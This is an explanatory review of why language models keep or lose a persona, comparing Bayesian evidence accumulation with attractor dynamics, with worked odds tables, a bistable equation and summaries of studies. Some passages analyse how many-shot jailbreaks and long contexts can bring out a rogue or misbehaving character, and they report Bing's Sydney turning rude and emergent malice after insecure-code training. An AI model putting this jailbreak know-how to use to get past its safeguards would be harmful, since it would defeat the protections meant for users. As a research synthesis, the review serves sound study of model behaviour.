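# Bayesian evidence accumulation and attractor dynamics as explanations of persona stability in language models

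## What a persona is and the two explanations of why it lasts

A persona is a stable pattern of traits, style and behaviour expressed in a language model's text, such as a chatbot's polite assistant or a pirate in a role-playing game. Persona stability is the tendency of a large language model to keep writing as the same character over a conversation. There are two main explanations for it. In the Bayesian explanation, the model in effect assigns probabilities to the characters that could be writing, and each new piece of text shifts those probabilities. In the attractor explanation, certain characters are states that the conversation moves back toward after a disturbance. Both ideas grew out of informal essays about chatbots in 2022 and 2023, and writers still mix their vocabularies, although the two explanations sometimes lead to different predictions.

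### How a model comes to write as someone

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of three hundred words takes roughly four hundred of these rounds.

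A model's context is the text available to it when it produces the next token. In a chatbot, this includes the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and whatever the model has written so far. Nothing else from the conversation carries over from one round to the next. So if a model is still writing as a pirate after five hundred words, the cause must lie either in its training or in those five hundred words, many of which the model wrote as the pirate.

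In pretraining, the first of two training phases, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Much of that text is written by people or about them, and to predict it well the model needs some representation of what they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. David writes her a lukewarm reference, which a model would have a hard time predicting if it didn't keep track of his ambitions.

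Developers can turn a pretrained model into a rough chatbot by formatting the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's lines. In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the real one. In post-training, the second phase of training, developers change the model itself so that it is more likely to give helpful, accurate and harmless replies in the Assistant's turn. This produces a default character, the Assistant, which appears unless something in the context calls for a different one.

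Saying that a model "writes as" a character therefore describes its text, in which each token is roughly what one would expect if someone with those traits were writing. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, compares the character to Hamlet, whose psychology people discuss without thinking that he exists. A model can also generate text without writing as the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the sentence as though it were inside a programming notebook's data file, producing several lines of closing brackets and version numbers instead of a poem.

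### Three facts that need explaining

Characters persist, sometimes return after a disturbance, and sometimes switch suddenly. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an agent that did all three. "Paul" was an always-on personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, and its user talked to it over the chat service Discord. Between conversations, a scheduled job sent it "heartbeat" messages to make it check whether anything needed doing. One day in February 2026, after a run of heartbeats, the user said hello. The agent replied by referring to Paul as somebody else and said it had no way to send messages on Discord.

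The character was lost because of a fault in the surrounding software, though Fraile Navarro first suspected the repetitive heartbeats. The software supplied the description of Paul in the system prompt when a session started but left it out on every later turn, while keeping the conversation history in place. This made a useful experiment possible, since one could now add or remove the description without changing the history.

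With the description present on every turn, the Paul persona persisted in all 46 tests, including one that replayed the original incident word for word. It could also outlast the description for a time. In 20 sessions that began with a rich exchange with a human, the agent still answered as Paul on the next turn, after the description was gone. Default characters can be stable too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked three open models through conversations of up to 15 turns and found that they stayed close to the Assistant when discussing coding or writing.

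The same three models, however, moved well away from the Assistant in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work on assigned characters, in which significant drift appeared within as few as eight rounds. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark covering 23 models, shows substantial drift for some of them in long coding sessions. Its sessions are much longer than 15 turns, which may explain why the result differs from that of Lu and colleagues, but the models and measures also differ.

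The evidence for return is more mixed. When Fraile Navarro removed Paul's description and then restored it within the same conversation, Paul came back in all five sessions, but with the help of the restored description. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) provides a better test of unaided return. Kaplanski fed a small model, gpt-4o-mini, its own output for 30 steps and inserted foreign text along the way. Many runs shifted to a different kind of text and later came back. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 16% of runs shifted and were still there at the end, however much text Kaplanski inserted, up to 400 tokens. Part of the reason is that the inserted text had usually dropped out of the model's context by the end. Kaplanski also grouped texts by similar content, which is a looser category than a character.

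An agent can also seem to return to its persona without having done so. In the original incident, the user objected ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate") and the agent went back to chatting normally. Fraile Navarro later asked 18 agents that had recovered in this way who was speaking. One answered as Paul, and the other 17 identified themselves first as Claude, the model's default identity. All 17 agents in the comparison group, which had the description throughout, answered as Paul.

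When the description was missing, a single heartbeat was enough to cause a sudden switch. All ten sessions in that condition failed in some way, and in eight the agent openly treated Paul as a third party. Failure was no more frequent after fifteen heartbeats, which slow erosion would not easily explain. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports a less abrupt version of this pattern. As examples of a new behaviour accumulate in the context, the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B follows an S-shaped curve, changing little with the first examples and then a great deal with a few more.

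### The two explanations in ordinary words

The first explanation is Bayesian evidence accumulation, named after Bayes's rule for revising probabilities. The model behaves as if it keeps a running guess about who is writing. Training makes some characters likely from the start, with the Assistant usually far ahead. Each piece of text then makes the characters who would plausibly have written it more likely and the rest less likely. A character lasts because evidence for it keeps accumulating, partly from the model's own replies. It gives way when the contrary evidence outweighs the evidence for it, and returns if enough new evidence favours it. On this account, Paul disappeared because, without the description, a bare automatic message and a mechanical reply to it looked more like Claude's work than Paul's.

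The second explanation borrows from the study of dynamical systems, where an attractor is a state, or set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances. A marble in a bowl is the usual example. A light push makes it roll up the side and back down, but a hard one sends it over the rim into the next bowl, where it stays. If some characters are attractors, a conversation that strays a little will return without anyone supplying new reasons, and one that strays too far will settle somewhere else. Paul would then be a point on the side of a bowl, with the default Claude identity at the bottom and the description keeping the conversation from rolling down. Fraile Navarro's own reading is similar, in that the description holds the agent away from the identity that training gave it.

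If accumulated evidence keeps a persona stable, a long history in character should make the persona harder to dislodge for as long as that history remains in the context. If the shape of the attractor landscape keeps it stable, its stability depends only on the conversation's current position in that landscape, regardless of how the conversation got there.

### Where the explanations come from

The first explanation goes back to the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Janus compared a trained model to the laws of physics, which have no personality and favour no outcome, and its characters to the things that happen under those laws. The prompt sets up a situation, and the model continues it by repeatedly drawing a token from its predictions given the text so far and adding it to the text. The text in effect selects the character.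 This view explains well how one model can produce many characters, but it explains less well why any of them should last. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what people talk to when they use a language model, likewise describes the simulator view's characters as ephemeral.

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, from March 2023, added a mathematical account of how a persona is selected and also described some personas as attractors. Nardo's example is a character called Bob, who is written to hate croissants. Bob may be sincere, or he may secretly love croissants and be hiding it from a tyrannical regime. The model's output blends the two readings, and their weights change "in a roughly-bayesian way" as text arrives. Nardo then conjectured that rogue characters, such as the secret croissant-lover, are "attractor states", reasoning that one rebellious line rules out the sincere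 character, while an obedient line is consistent with both. As evidence, Nardo cited a published set of examples in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned rude and never turned polite again. People had collected those examples because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so they are a poor guide to how often it recovered.

After that the two vocabularies developed largely apart. In 2025 Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. Later in 2025, *Drift No More?* proposed a simple model of long conversations in which drift levels off. Ko and Geiping also had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial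 topics and found that each model ended up in its own region of a space where similar texts lie close together. They call these regions "attractor-like", and this caution is fair because arriving at the same place from several openings is weaker evidence of an attractor than returning to it after a push.

### The persona selection model

The current statement of the selection view is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published at Anthropic in February 2026. They don't claim the idea is new, and they credit janus among others. In their account, pretraining gives a model a distribution of possible characters. Post-training then works like evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example gives more weight to the versions of the Assistant that would have given that reply and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation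 can narrow it further or shift it.

The best support for the Bayesian explanation comes from surprising results in training. A model trained to insert security holes into code may also start to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if the training examples are evidence about what sort of person writes such code, but it is puzzling if the model has learned only a bad coding habit. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader malice does not appear, because writing insecure code on request is not evidence of bad character. These results make updating within a conversation more plausible, but because they concern training, they don't show how a persona behaves after a disturbance.

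Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete the model is. The views they consider range from the Assistant being a mask worn by an alien agent with its own goals to the underlying system being a neutral engine, with all the goals belonging to the characters it runs. One of their experiments counts against the purest version of the neutral-engine view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin toss. Heads meant the Assistant would get an easy probability problem, and tails meant it would be asked to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. Claude completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its pretrained predecessor gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A fair coin does not favour heads, so the Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced how Claude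 completed the user's message. A persistent bias like this could be a strong starting probability or a pull toward a preferred state, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

Anthropic also leaves open whether the model will remain a good guide as post-training grows longer and more intensive, since pretraining supplies the characters. Marks and colleagues had not noticed it becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they describe this as an intuition.

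### Where the explanations can be compared

Both explanations can account for persistence, return and sudden switching when these are described loosely, so telling them apart requires more detail. The first test is whether a character comes back by itself after a disturbance or only when new text supports it. The second is how much contrary text it takes before another character becomes more probable than the first, and whether that amount grows with the length of the preceding conversation. The third comes from attacks that fill the context with worked examples, or "shots", of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The effect of adding shots follows a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and an adequate explanation of persona stability should account for that shape.

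## The first explanation: a probability over characters, updated by the text

The Bayesian explanation treats the character who is writing as an unknown and the text so far as evidence about it. Someone reading a novel with its cover missing could guess the author in the same way, starting from which authors are common and revising the guess with every page. Unlike the reader, a language model also writes the next page, and what it writes depends on the guess.

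### The model step by step

This explanation assumes a set of characters that could be writing the text, such as the Assistant, a pirate and a rogue version of the Assistant. Training gives each character a prior, which is its probability before considering the context, and the priors add up to 1. Each character also has a likelihood for any piece of text, which is the probability that the character would write it. For example, "Ahoy" has a high likelihood under the pirate and a low one under the Assistant.

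Bayes's rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of a character once the evidence counts. One multiplies the character's prior by the likelihood of the text so far, then divides by the sum of the same product over all characters:

P(character | text) = P(character) × P(text | character) / Σ P(character) × P(text | character)

The next reply comes from a mixture. Each character has its own probability of giving a certain reply, and the language model's probability is the average of these, with the posteriors as weights:

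P(reply | text) = Σ P(reply | character, text) × P(character | text)

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact version of this definition, with "tasks" in place of characters. In that version, the context affects the next item only through the posterior over tasks. The formula above also conditions each character's predictions on the text, because a character in a conversation has to react to the latest question.

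With only two characters, odds are easier to handle than probabilities. The odds of the rogue character against the Assistant are its probability divided by the Assistant's, and each new reply multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable that reply is under the rogue character. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds now = log prior odds + the sum of the log likelihood ratios of the replies

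*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses this form. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), converts the log odds back to a probability. Its graph is S-shaped, nearly flat where the log odds are far below or far above zero and steepest at zero, where the two characters are equally probable.

### A rogue character at odds of 1 to 99

Suppose the rogue character starts with a probability of 1% and the Assistant with 99%. The rogue character's replies are curt 60% of the time and friendly 40%, while the Assistant's are curt 20% of the time and friendly 80%. A curt reply is therefore three times as likely under the rogue character. The natural logarithm of 1/99 is −4.60 and that of 3 is 1.10, so after n curt replies the log odds in favor of the rogue character are −4.60 + 1.10n.

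| Curt replies in the context | Log odds | Probability of the rogue character | Chance that the next reply is curt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | −3.50 | 3% | 21% |
| 2 | −2.40 | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | −1.30 | 21% | 29% |
| 4 | −0.20 | 45% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 71% | 48% |
| 6 | 2.00 | 88% | 55% |
| 7 | 3.10 | 96% | 58% |
| 8 | 4.19 | 99% | 59% |

The log odds cross zero at the fifth reply. The first two replies together raise the rogue character's probability by only seven percentage points, while the fourth and fifth together raise it by fifty, although every reply is equally strong evidence. So a switch can look sudden even when nothing in the text changes suddenly. The last column levels off just under 60% because the rogue character is curt only 60% of the time.

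A friendly reply is half as likely under the rogue character as under the Assistant, so it lowers the log odds of the rogue character by 0.69. It takes more than one friendly reply to cancel a curt one. Nardo's argument about rogue characters is the extreme case of this imbalance, where the sincere character has zero probability of saying the rebellious line.

### Why a text predictor might behave this way

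The training objective gives a reason to expect a language model to learn something like Bayes's rule, even though nobody programs it in. If every training text were produced by picking a writer at random and having that writer produce the text, the predictor with the lowest possible average error would be exactly the mixture described above. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) call this general idea the "latent (hidden) posterior model" in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, and they cite the persona selection model as one statement of it. They note that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, would match the mixture exactly only with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, so a trained one approximates it.

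The earliest detailed argument concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context without any change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the example of the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 ranks "Polish" highest as the next word. This is surprising because ordinary biographies usually go from a person's nationality to their occupation, and rarely to another person. The paper's explanation is that, to predict documents well, a model has to infer a hidden "concept" that runs through each one, such as the format of a short biography, and it can infer the same concept from a list of examples that share it.

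Xie and colleagues proved this for an artificial world of text. Each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. Let r be the average log likelihood ratio, per example, for a rival concept against the true one. After n examples, their likelihood under the rival is e^(nr) times their likelihood under the true concept. If r settles at a negative value, this factor shrinks exponentially and the true concept ends up with all the weight. The arithmetic is the same as in the table, where the Assistant's r was −1.10 per reply.

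The proof assumes that the true concept is among those in the pretraining data and gives every token a nonzero probability. It also assumes that the separators between examples don't strongly favour one concept. Most important, the concepts must be distinguishable, meaning that each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples destroy. The proof measures this information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio between two sources when the text comes from one of them. Under these assumptions, the predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they carry more information, while the loss from the jumps stays fixed.

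To test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor, Xie and colleagues built a small synthetic dataset with five concepts and about ten million tokens. Transformers trained on it learned from examples in their prompts, and did better with more and longer examples. They lost this ability when the pretraining data contained only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining. If characters work like concepts, a context can bring out only a character that training supplied the material for.

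None of these experiments involved characters. Extending the results to them is natural, because the writer usually stays the same throughout a document, but it remains an analogy. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper on causal learning, also stresses that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. According to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey that credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning, later work has loosened the assumptions. One result bounds the error from not knowing which of a mixture's N components applies by log(N)/τ, where τ is the length of the context, so the bound shrinks as the context grows.

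### How much text it takes

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the mixture to misbehaviour. They give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and write the language model's distribution over texts as a sum of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the prior of the ill-behaved part. A second number, β, measures how easy the two parts are to tell apart. In text typical of the ill-behaved part, each further sentence must on average add more than β to its log odds. The third, γ, is negative, and the ill-behaved part's expected score must stay at or below it whatever text comes before. Under these conditions, for any small margin ε, there is a text of length

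(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. A long enough context can therefore bring out any behaviour that a distinguishable part of the mixture contains, however small that part's prior.

The guaranteed length depends on the prior α only through its logarithm. With α at 1% and ε at 0.1, the bracket comes to 8.3. Lowering α to 0.01% raises it to 12.9, so the guaranteed length grows by a little over half. Doubling β halves the length. In the worked example, a typical stretch of the rogue character's text is 60% curt, and the average reply adds 0.38 to the log odds, while a curt one adds 1.10. Such text would need about twelve replies to bring the log odds to zero on average, whereas five are enough if every reply is curt.

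Treating a language model as a mixture assumes little by itself, because any probability distribution can be split into parts, as Wolf and colleagues point out in defence of the assumption. They also require that no preceding text can make the ill-behaved part behave well, and that its sentences never stop helping to distinguish it from the other part. Both are strong requirements. If the two parts become harder to tell apart as the text gets longer, the required length may grow faster than the logarithm of 1/α. This may happen, because models fitted to real data often need evidence to accumulate more slowly than the number of examples. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and the length it gives is an upper bound.

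They estimated these quantities roughly, using a separately trained model as a stand-in for the ill-behaved part, because nobody can extract the true parts from a language model. For models of the Llama family and behaviours such as a lack of agreeableness, log 1/α came out between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20 per sentence. Taken literally, the priors lie between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, yet a few sentences would overcome them. For agreeableness in Llama 2 13B Chat, the estimate was three sentences, close to where the model's behaviour changed. The individual values of α and β deserve less trust, because they come from fitting a straight line to what is only an upper bound in the theory.

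In the same experiments, the estimated β was about five times smaller for a pretrained model than for one that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training based on people's ratings of replies. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also stronger evidence of a badly behaved character when it occurs. The worked example shows how this could backfire. If training cuts the rogue character's prior to one in ten thousand and makes the Assistant curt only 2% of the time, a curt reply becomes thirty times likelier under the rogue character than under the Assistant, and the log odds cross zero at the third reply, two earlier than before.

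### What the plain model predicts

In the basic version of the model, the characters are fixed and replies are independent of one another given the character. This version makes fairly definite predictions about personas.

A persona persists because evidence for it accumulates. If the conversation opens with twenty friendly replies, the rogue character's log odds fall from −4.60 to −18.46. It then takes seventeen curt replies to bring them back above zero, compared with five at the start. Wolf and colleagues proved a version of this for their mixture. The length of contrary text that they guarantee is sufficient grows in proportion to the well-behaved text at the start of the context. In a conversation, the model's own replies have the same effect, because an early refusal is evidence that the writer is someone who refuses.

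Because the evidence is summed, its order should make no difference. Ten curt replies followed by ten friendly ones should leave the same posterior as the reverse. Conversely, a predictor that ignores order entirely must, under mild conditions, behave as if it had a prior over some hidden quantity and updated it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point to this result, a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

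Real networks are sensitive to order. When Xie and colleagues gave their small transformer sets of four examples in all 24 possible orders, accuracy within a set varied by 10% to 40%. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025) argues for measuring how much such effects worsen prediction, since a predictor can depend on order and still predict nearly as well as the Bayesian one. In its experiments, predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the frequencies seen so far, especially when there were few examples. Sensitivity to order is a harder test to apply to conversations, because the replies are not independent. An apology after an insult means something different from an insult after an apology, so even a perfectly Bayesian reader would take their order into account.

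The plain model also has no preferred state to return to. The Assistant's high prior enters the sum once, as a constant, so it doesn't keep pulling the conversation back. It contributes −4.60 regardless of how many replies there have been or how far the conversation has moved from the Assistant. Recovery requires new text that favours the Assistant, or the loss of old text that counted against it.

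The model's own replies don't, on average, shift the probability back toward the Assistant. After two curt replies, the rogue character has a probability of 8.3%. The next reply has a 23% chance of being curt, which would raise that probability to 21.4%, and a 77% chance of being friendly, which would lower it to 4.3%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average exactly the current probability. The posterior of an ideal Bayesian predictor that continues its own text is always a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Individual conversations will still move toward one character or the other.

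Training can make a character improbable without removing it. Unless the character's prior is exactly zero, some context can still make it probable. Marks and colleagues describe jailbreaks that use many examples as "overwhelming evidence" that the Assistant complies with all requests. In their version, the context changes which Assistant is writing and need not bring in a different character, but the Bayesian update is the same. Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted a Bayesian formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned model started with a lower prior on unsafe behaviours, but its fitted posterior still approached its maximum after enough examples.

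### Fitting a posterior and computing one

"The model holds a probability over characters" could mean two things. The weak claim is that a language model's replies change with the text roughly as they would if a posterior over characters determined them. The strong claim is that the network computes such a posterior, so that some quantity inside it represents the probability of a character and controls what the model writes. Predictions about thresholds and recovery need only the weak claim, but finding that quantity in the model's activations requires the strong claim to be true.

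A good fit supports the weak claim but is little evidence for the strong one. Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula describes how models respond to examples about as well as non-Bayesian formulas do. They concede this limit, calling the Bayesian reading "compatible" with the behaviour of real models without claiming to have proved it.

Falck and colleagues tested whether language models' predictions stay the same on average as the models continue a sequence, as a martingale's must. In one experiment, they showed models the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them predict more. Most models passed over 25 further tosses, though GPT-4 sometimes failed. Over 100 further tosses, the models deviated more often, and there were clear failures with other kinds of data. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

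This verdict on exact Bayesian inference seems right, at least for the models Falck and colleagues tested, which date from 2023 or earlier. It counts less against the weak claim, because small errors compound over a long continuation. A model that departs from the Bayesian rule at 1% of steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues designed their tests to allow for this, but a coin-tossing test still gives little idea of how large the errors would be for characters, where one reply can carry far more evidence than one toss.

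Some small networks come much closer to correct Bayesian updating. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes controlled tasks in which the correct posterior is known and small transformers approximate its predictions. The paper warns against inferring from this that training itself is a Bayesian update of the network's weights. For the same reason, the persona selection model's account of post-training needs separate support, even if a model updates correctly on its context.

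Asking a model for its probabilities is a poor way to measure them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models which answer without first reasoning in writing fail to state accurate posteriors, even in simple settings such as twenty questions. Reasoning helped considerably in that game, and with it Gemma-4-31B-it made mostly consistent updates for up to ten steps. However, stating a posterior is a different skill from writing in accordance with one, so a model that can't do the first may still do the second.

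## The second explanation: characters as states the conversation returns to

In the plain Bayesian model, a conversation that has moved away from the Assistant stays away until new text favours the Assistant. The attractor explanation adds a tendency to move back. The idea of an attractor comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change step by step according to a rule, such as pendulums and animal populations. The term has a fairly exact meaning there, but the claim that the Assistant is an attractor only becomes exact once we specify what is moving, what rule it follows, and how to tell when it has come back.

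### State, rule, noise and distance

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next. For a chatbot, the complete state is the whole context. The rule includes the language model, whoever writes the other side of the conversation, the program that picks the tokens, and any software that adds or removes text. The fault that made the Paul persona disappear changed the rule even though the model stayed the same.

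The rule is also noisy, because the program picks tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. A conversation near an attractor therefore fluctuates around it, and an unusual run of tokens can occasionally move it away permanently. Under these conditions, stability means how long a character usually lasts.

Judging whether a conversation has strayed or returned also requires a measure of distance. Edit distance counts the letters that must change to turn one text into another. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Neither measures character directly, so the same pirate's remarks about tax law and about soup may be far apart on both measures.

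Another difficulty is that a conversation only gets longer, so its full state never repeats. Some summary of it, such as how much the latest reply sounds like the Assistant, can return to an earlier value. But that summary is the same for a polite reply after fifty insults and a polite reply after none, and the two conversations may continue quite differently. Calling a character an attractor therefore assumes that some summary is good enough to predict where the conversation goes next.

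The Bayesian model also summarises the conversation so far, as the log odds between two characters, but a given reply shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever their current value. In an attractor model, the shift depends on the current state, so a conversation can drift back towards a character even when the new text favours neither.

### Turns, tokens and layers

People use the word "attractor" for processes on three scales. The process that matters most for personas runs from turn to turn. Each step adds a whole reply, and the question is whether the replies return to a character.

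Within a reply, the state changes from token to token. A model can get stuck at this scale, for example by repeating the same sentence over and over. This can happen in any character's voice, and a model that never gets stuck this way can still lose its persona over twenty turns.

The smallest scale is a single forward pass, the computation that produces the probabilities for one token. The model passes lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. In most language models, each layer has its own parameters, so no single rule repeats, and the process stops after a fixed number of layers. Long-run behavior therefore has no clear meaning at this scale. Layers may still map many different inputs to similar activations, which would help a character stay stable under small changes in wording. That could contribute to an attractor on the scale of turns, but it wouldn't show that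 one exists.

### Fixed points, basins, cycles and absorbing states

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It can be stable, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl, or unstable, like a marble balanced on the rim. Only a stable fixed point is an attractor, and its basin is the set of starting states from which the system ends up there.

An attractor can also be a cycle, a loop of states that the system repeats. If a disturbance pushes the system off the loop, it returns, though perhaps at a different point. A character could be an attractor in this looser sense, with the model alternating between joking and serious replies while staying the same character.

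An absorbing state is one that the system can't leave once it has entered, such as a conversation that the software has closed. It doesn't necessarily pull in nearby states, so a conversation that is nearly over may still go on for hours. An attractor does pull in nearby states, but noise can push the system out again. Nardo's rogue characters, which one rebellious line is supposed to reveal permanently, are closer to absorbing states than to attractors.

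### Two characters in one equation

A standard equation with two attractors shows how these ideas fit together:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

In this equation, x is the conversation's position on a line with the Assistant at −1 and a rogue character at +1, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. Steady outside pressure, such as a user who keeps encouraging the rogue character, is represented by h. The equation illustrates what having two stable characters would involve, but nobody has derived it from a language model.

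Without pressure, h is zero and x stops changing at −1, 0 and +1. The conversation returns to the Assistant at −1 from either side, since the speed is −0.17 at −0.9 and +0.23 at −1.1. For small displacements the speed of return is about twice the distance from −1, and this is the restoring force. Around 0 the signs are reversed, so 0 is an unstable fixed point and the border between the two basins.

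Suppose something pushes the conversation from −1 to −0.3. With no further pressure, it moves back to −0.65 after one unit of time and −0.92 after two. A slightly harder push, to +0.1, takes it across the border. Again with no further pressure, it moves to 0.26, 0.60 and 0.90 over the next three units and settles as the rogue character.

Steady pressure changes the landscape itself:

| Pressure h | Assistant state | Border between basins | Largest push the Assistant survives | Recovery rate | Rogue state |
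|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.15 |
| 0.40 | none | none | none | none | 1.16 |

As h rises, the Assistant state shifts a little toward the rogue character, and the border moves closer to the Assistant state. The two meet and vanish where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is zero, at x = −1/√3 ≈ −0.577. Putting this value into the equation gives h = 2/(3√3) ≈ +0.385. Beyond that point, even a small increase in pressure causes a large change of character, as x moves from −0.58 to about +1.15.

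Removing the pressure doesn't undo the change, because the rogue state is also stable at h = 0. The conversation switches back only when h falls below −0.385, which requires pressure toward the Assistant. The gap between the two switching points is called hysteresis. It isn't unique to attractors, since a Bayesian predictor that still has the earlier pressure in its context would also switch back late.

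The recovery rates suggest a more distinctive sign, which is that a persona held in place by this kind of landscape should recover more slowly as it approaches a switch. At h = 0, a small displacement shrinks by half in 0.35 units of time. At h = 0.38, this takes about ten times as long. With noise, the persona would often switch before h reached 0.385, because a very small push is enough near that point.

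### Repeated paraphrasing

The clearest attractors in language models' text involve no characters. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each paraphrase replaced the one before, so the state was a single text that could return to an earlier version.

The wording mostly alternated between two forms instead of moving further and further from the original. In a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini called it a "safeguard" in one round, a "protection" in the next and then a "safeguard" again.

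Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier. Their score is 1 minus the average length-scaled edit distance, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. In one of their tests, a direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, which would give a score of 0.32.

The proposed explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that strongly favours certain wordings will go back and forth between them. Over successive rounds, each text became easier to predict from the one before it, and the earlier text became almost as easy to predict from the later one. Other reversible tasks behaved similarly, with scores from 0.65 for making informal text formal to 0.87 for translating back and forth.

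When the researchers had the model write something different from both of the previous two versions, the cycle grew to three steps, so the attractor depends on the task as well as the model. The attractor persisted when they switched randomly between four prompts. It also persisted when they switched randomly between four models, which suggests that these models favour similar wordings.

The evidence is less clear on how much noise the cycle can withstand. Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more, but the two-step pattern persisted until the text turned into nonsense. However, the standard procedure kept noise low by generating ten candidates per round and continuing with the most probable one. Picking a candidate at random instead weakened the cycle.

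Wang and colleagues also edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while inserting or deleting words at random lowered it to 0.66 and swapping words to 0.62. This comes closer to testing for an attractor than watching where undisturbed texts end up. But because the edits continued throughout, the experiment measured how well the pattern survives constant interference, not how quickly a text recovers from a single disturbance. Some of the drop may also come from the edits themselves, which make any two versions less alike.

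### Models in conversation with themselves

Debates are closer to ordinary conversation. Ko and Geiping connected two copies of a model, told one to support a position and the other to oppose it, and let them talk for 20 turns (10 for Claude Opus, because of cost). They turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so they could compare debates on different topics, such as zoos and corporate tax. They then looked at where the embeddings of each model's final replies lay.

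To measure whether the models ended in separate regions, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between each model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, and divided it by the spread of that model's replies around their centre. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

That threshold is too easy to pass. The average squared distance between two groups of points includes the spread of each group, so the score can never be below 1. Two models whose final replies had the same distribution would score 2. Four of the eight models (Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus) scored below 2. Each one's nearest neighbour was Gemini Flash, whose replies were tightly packed and lay closer, on average, to the other model's centre than that model's own replies did. A tight group can still be distinguishable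 within a wide one, but these four scores aren't evidence of that.

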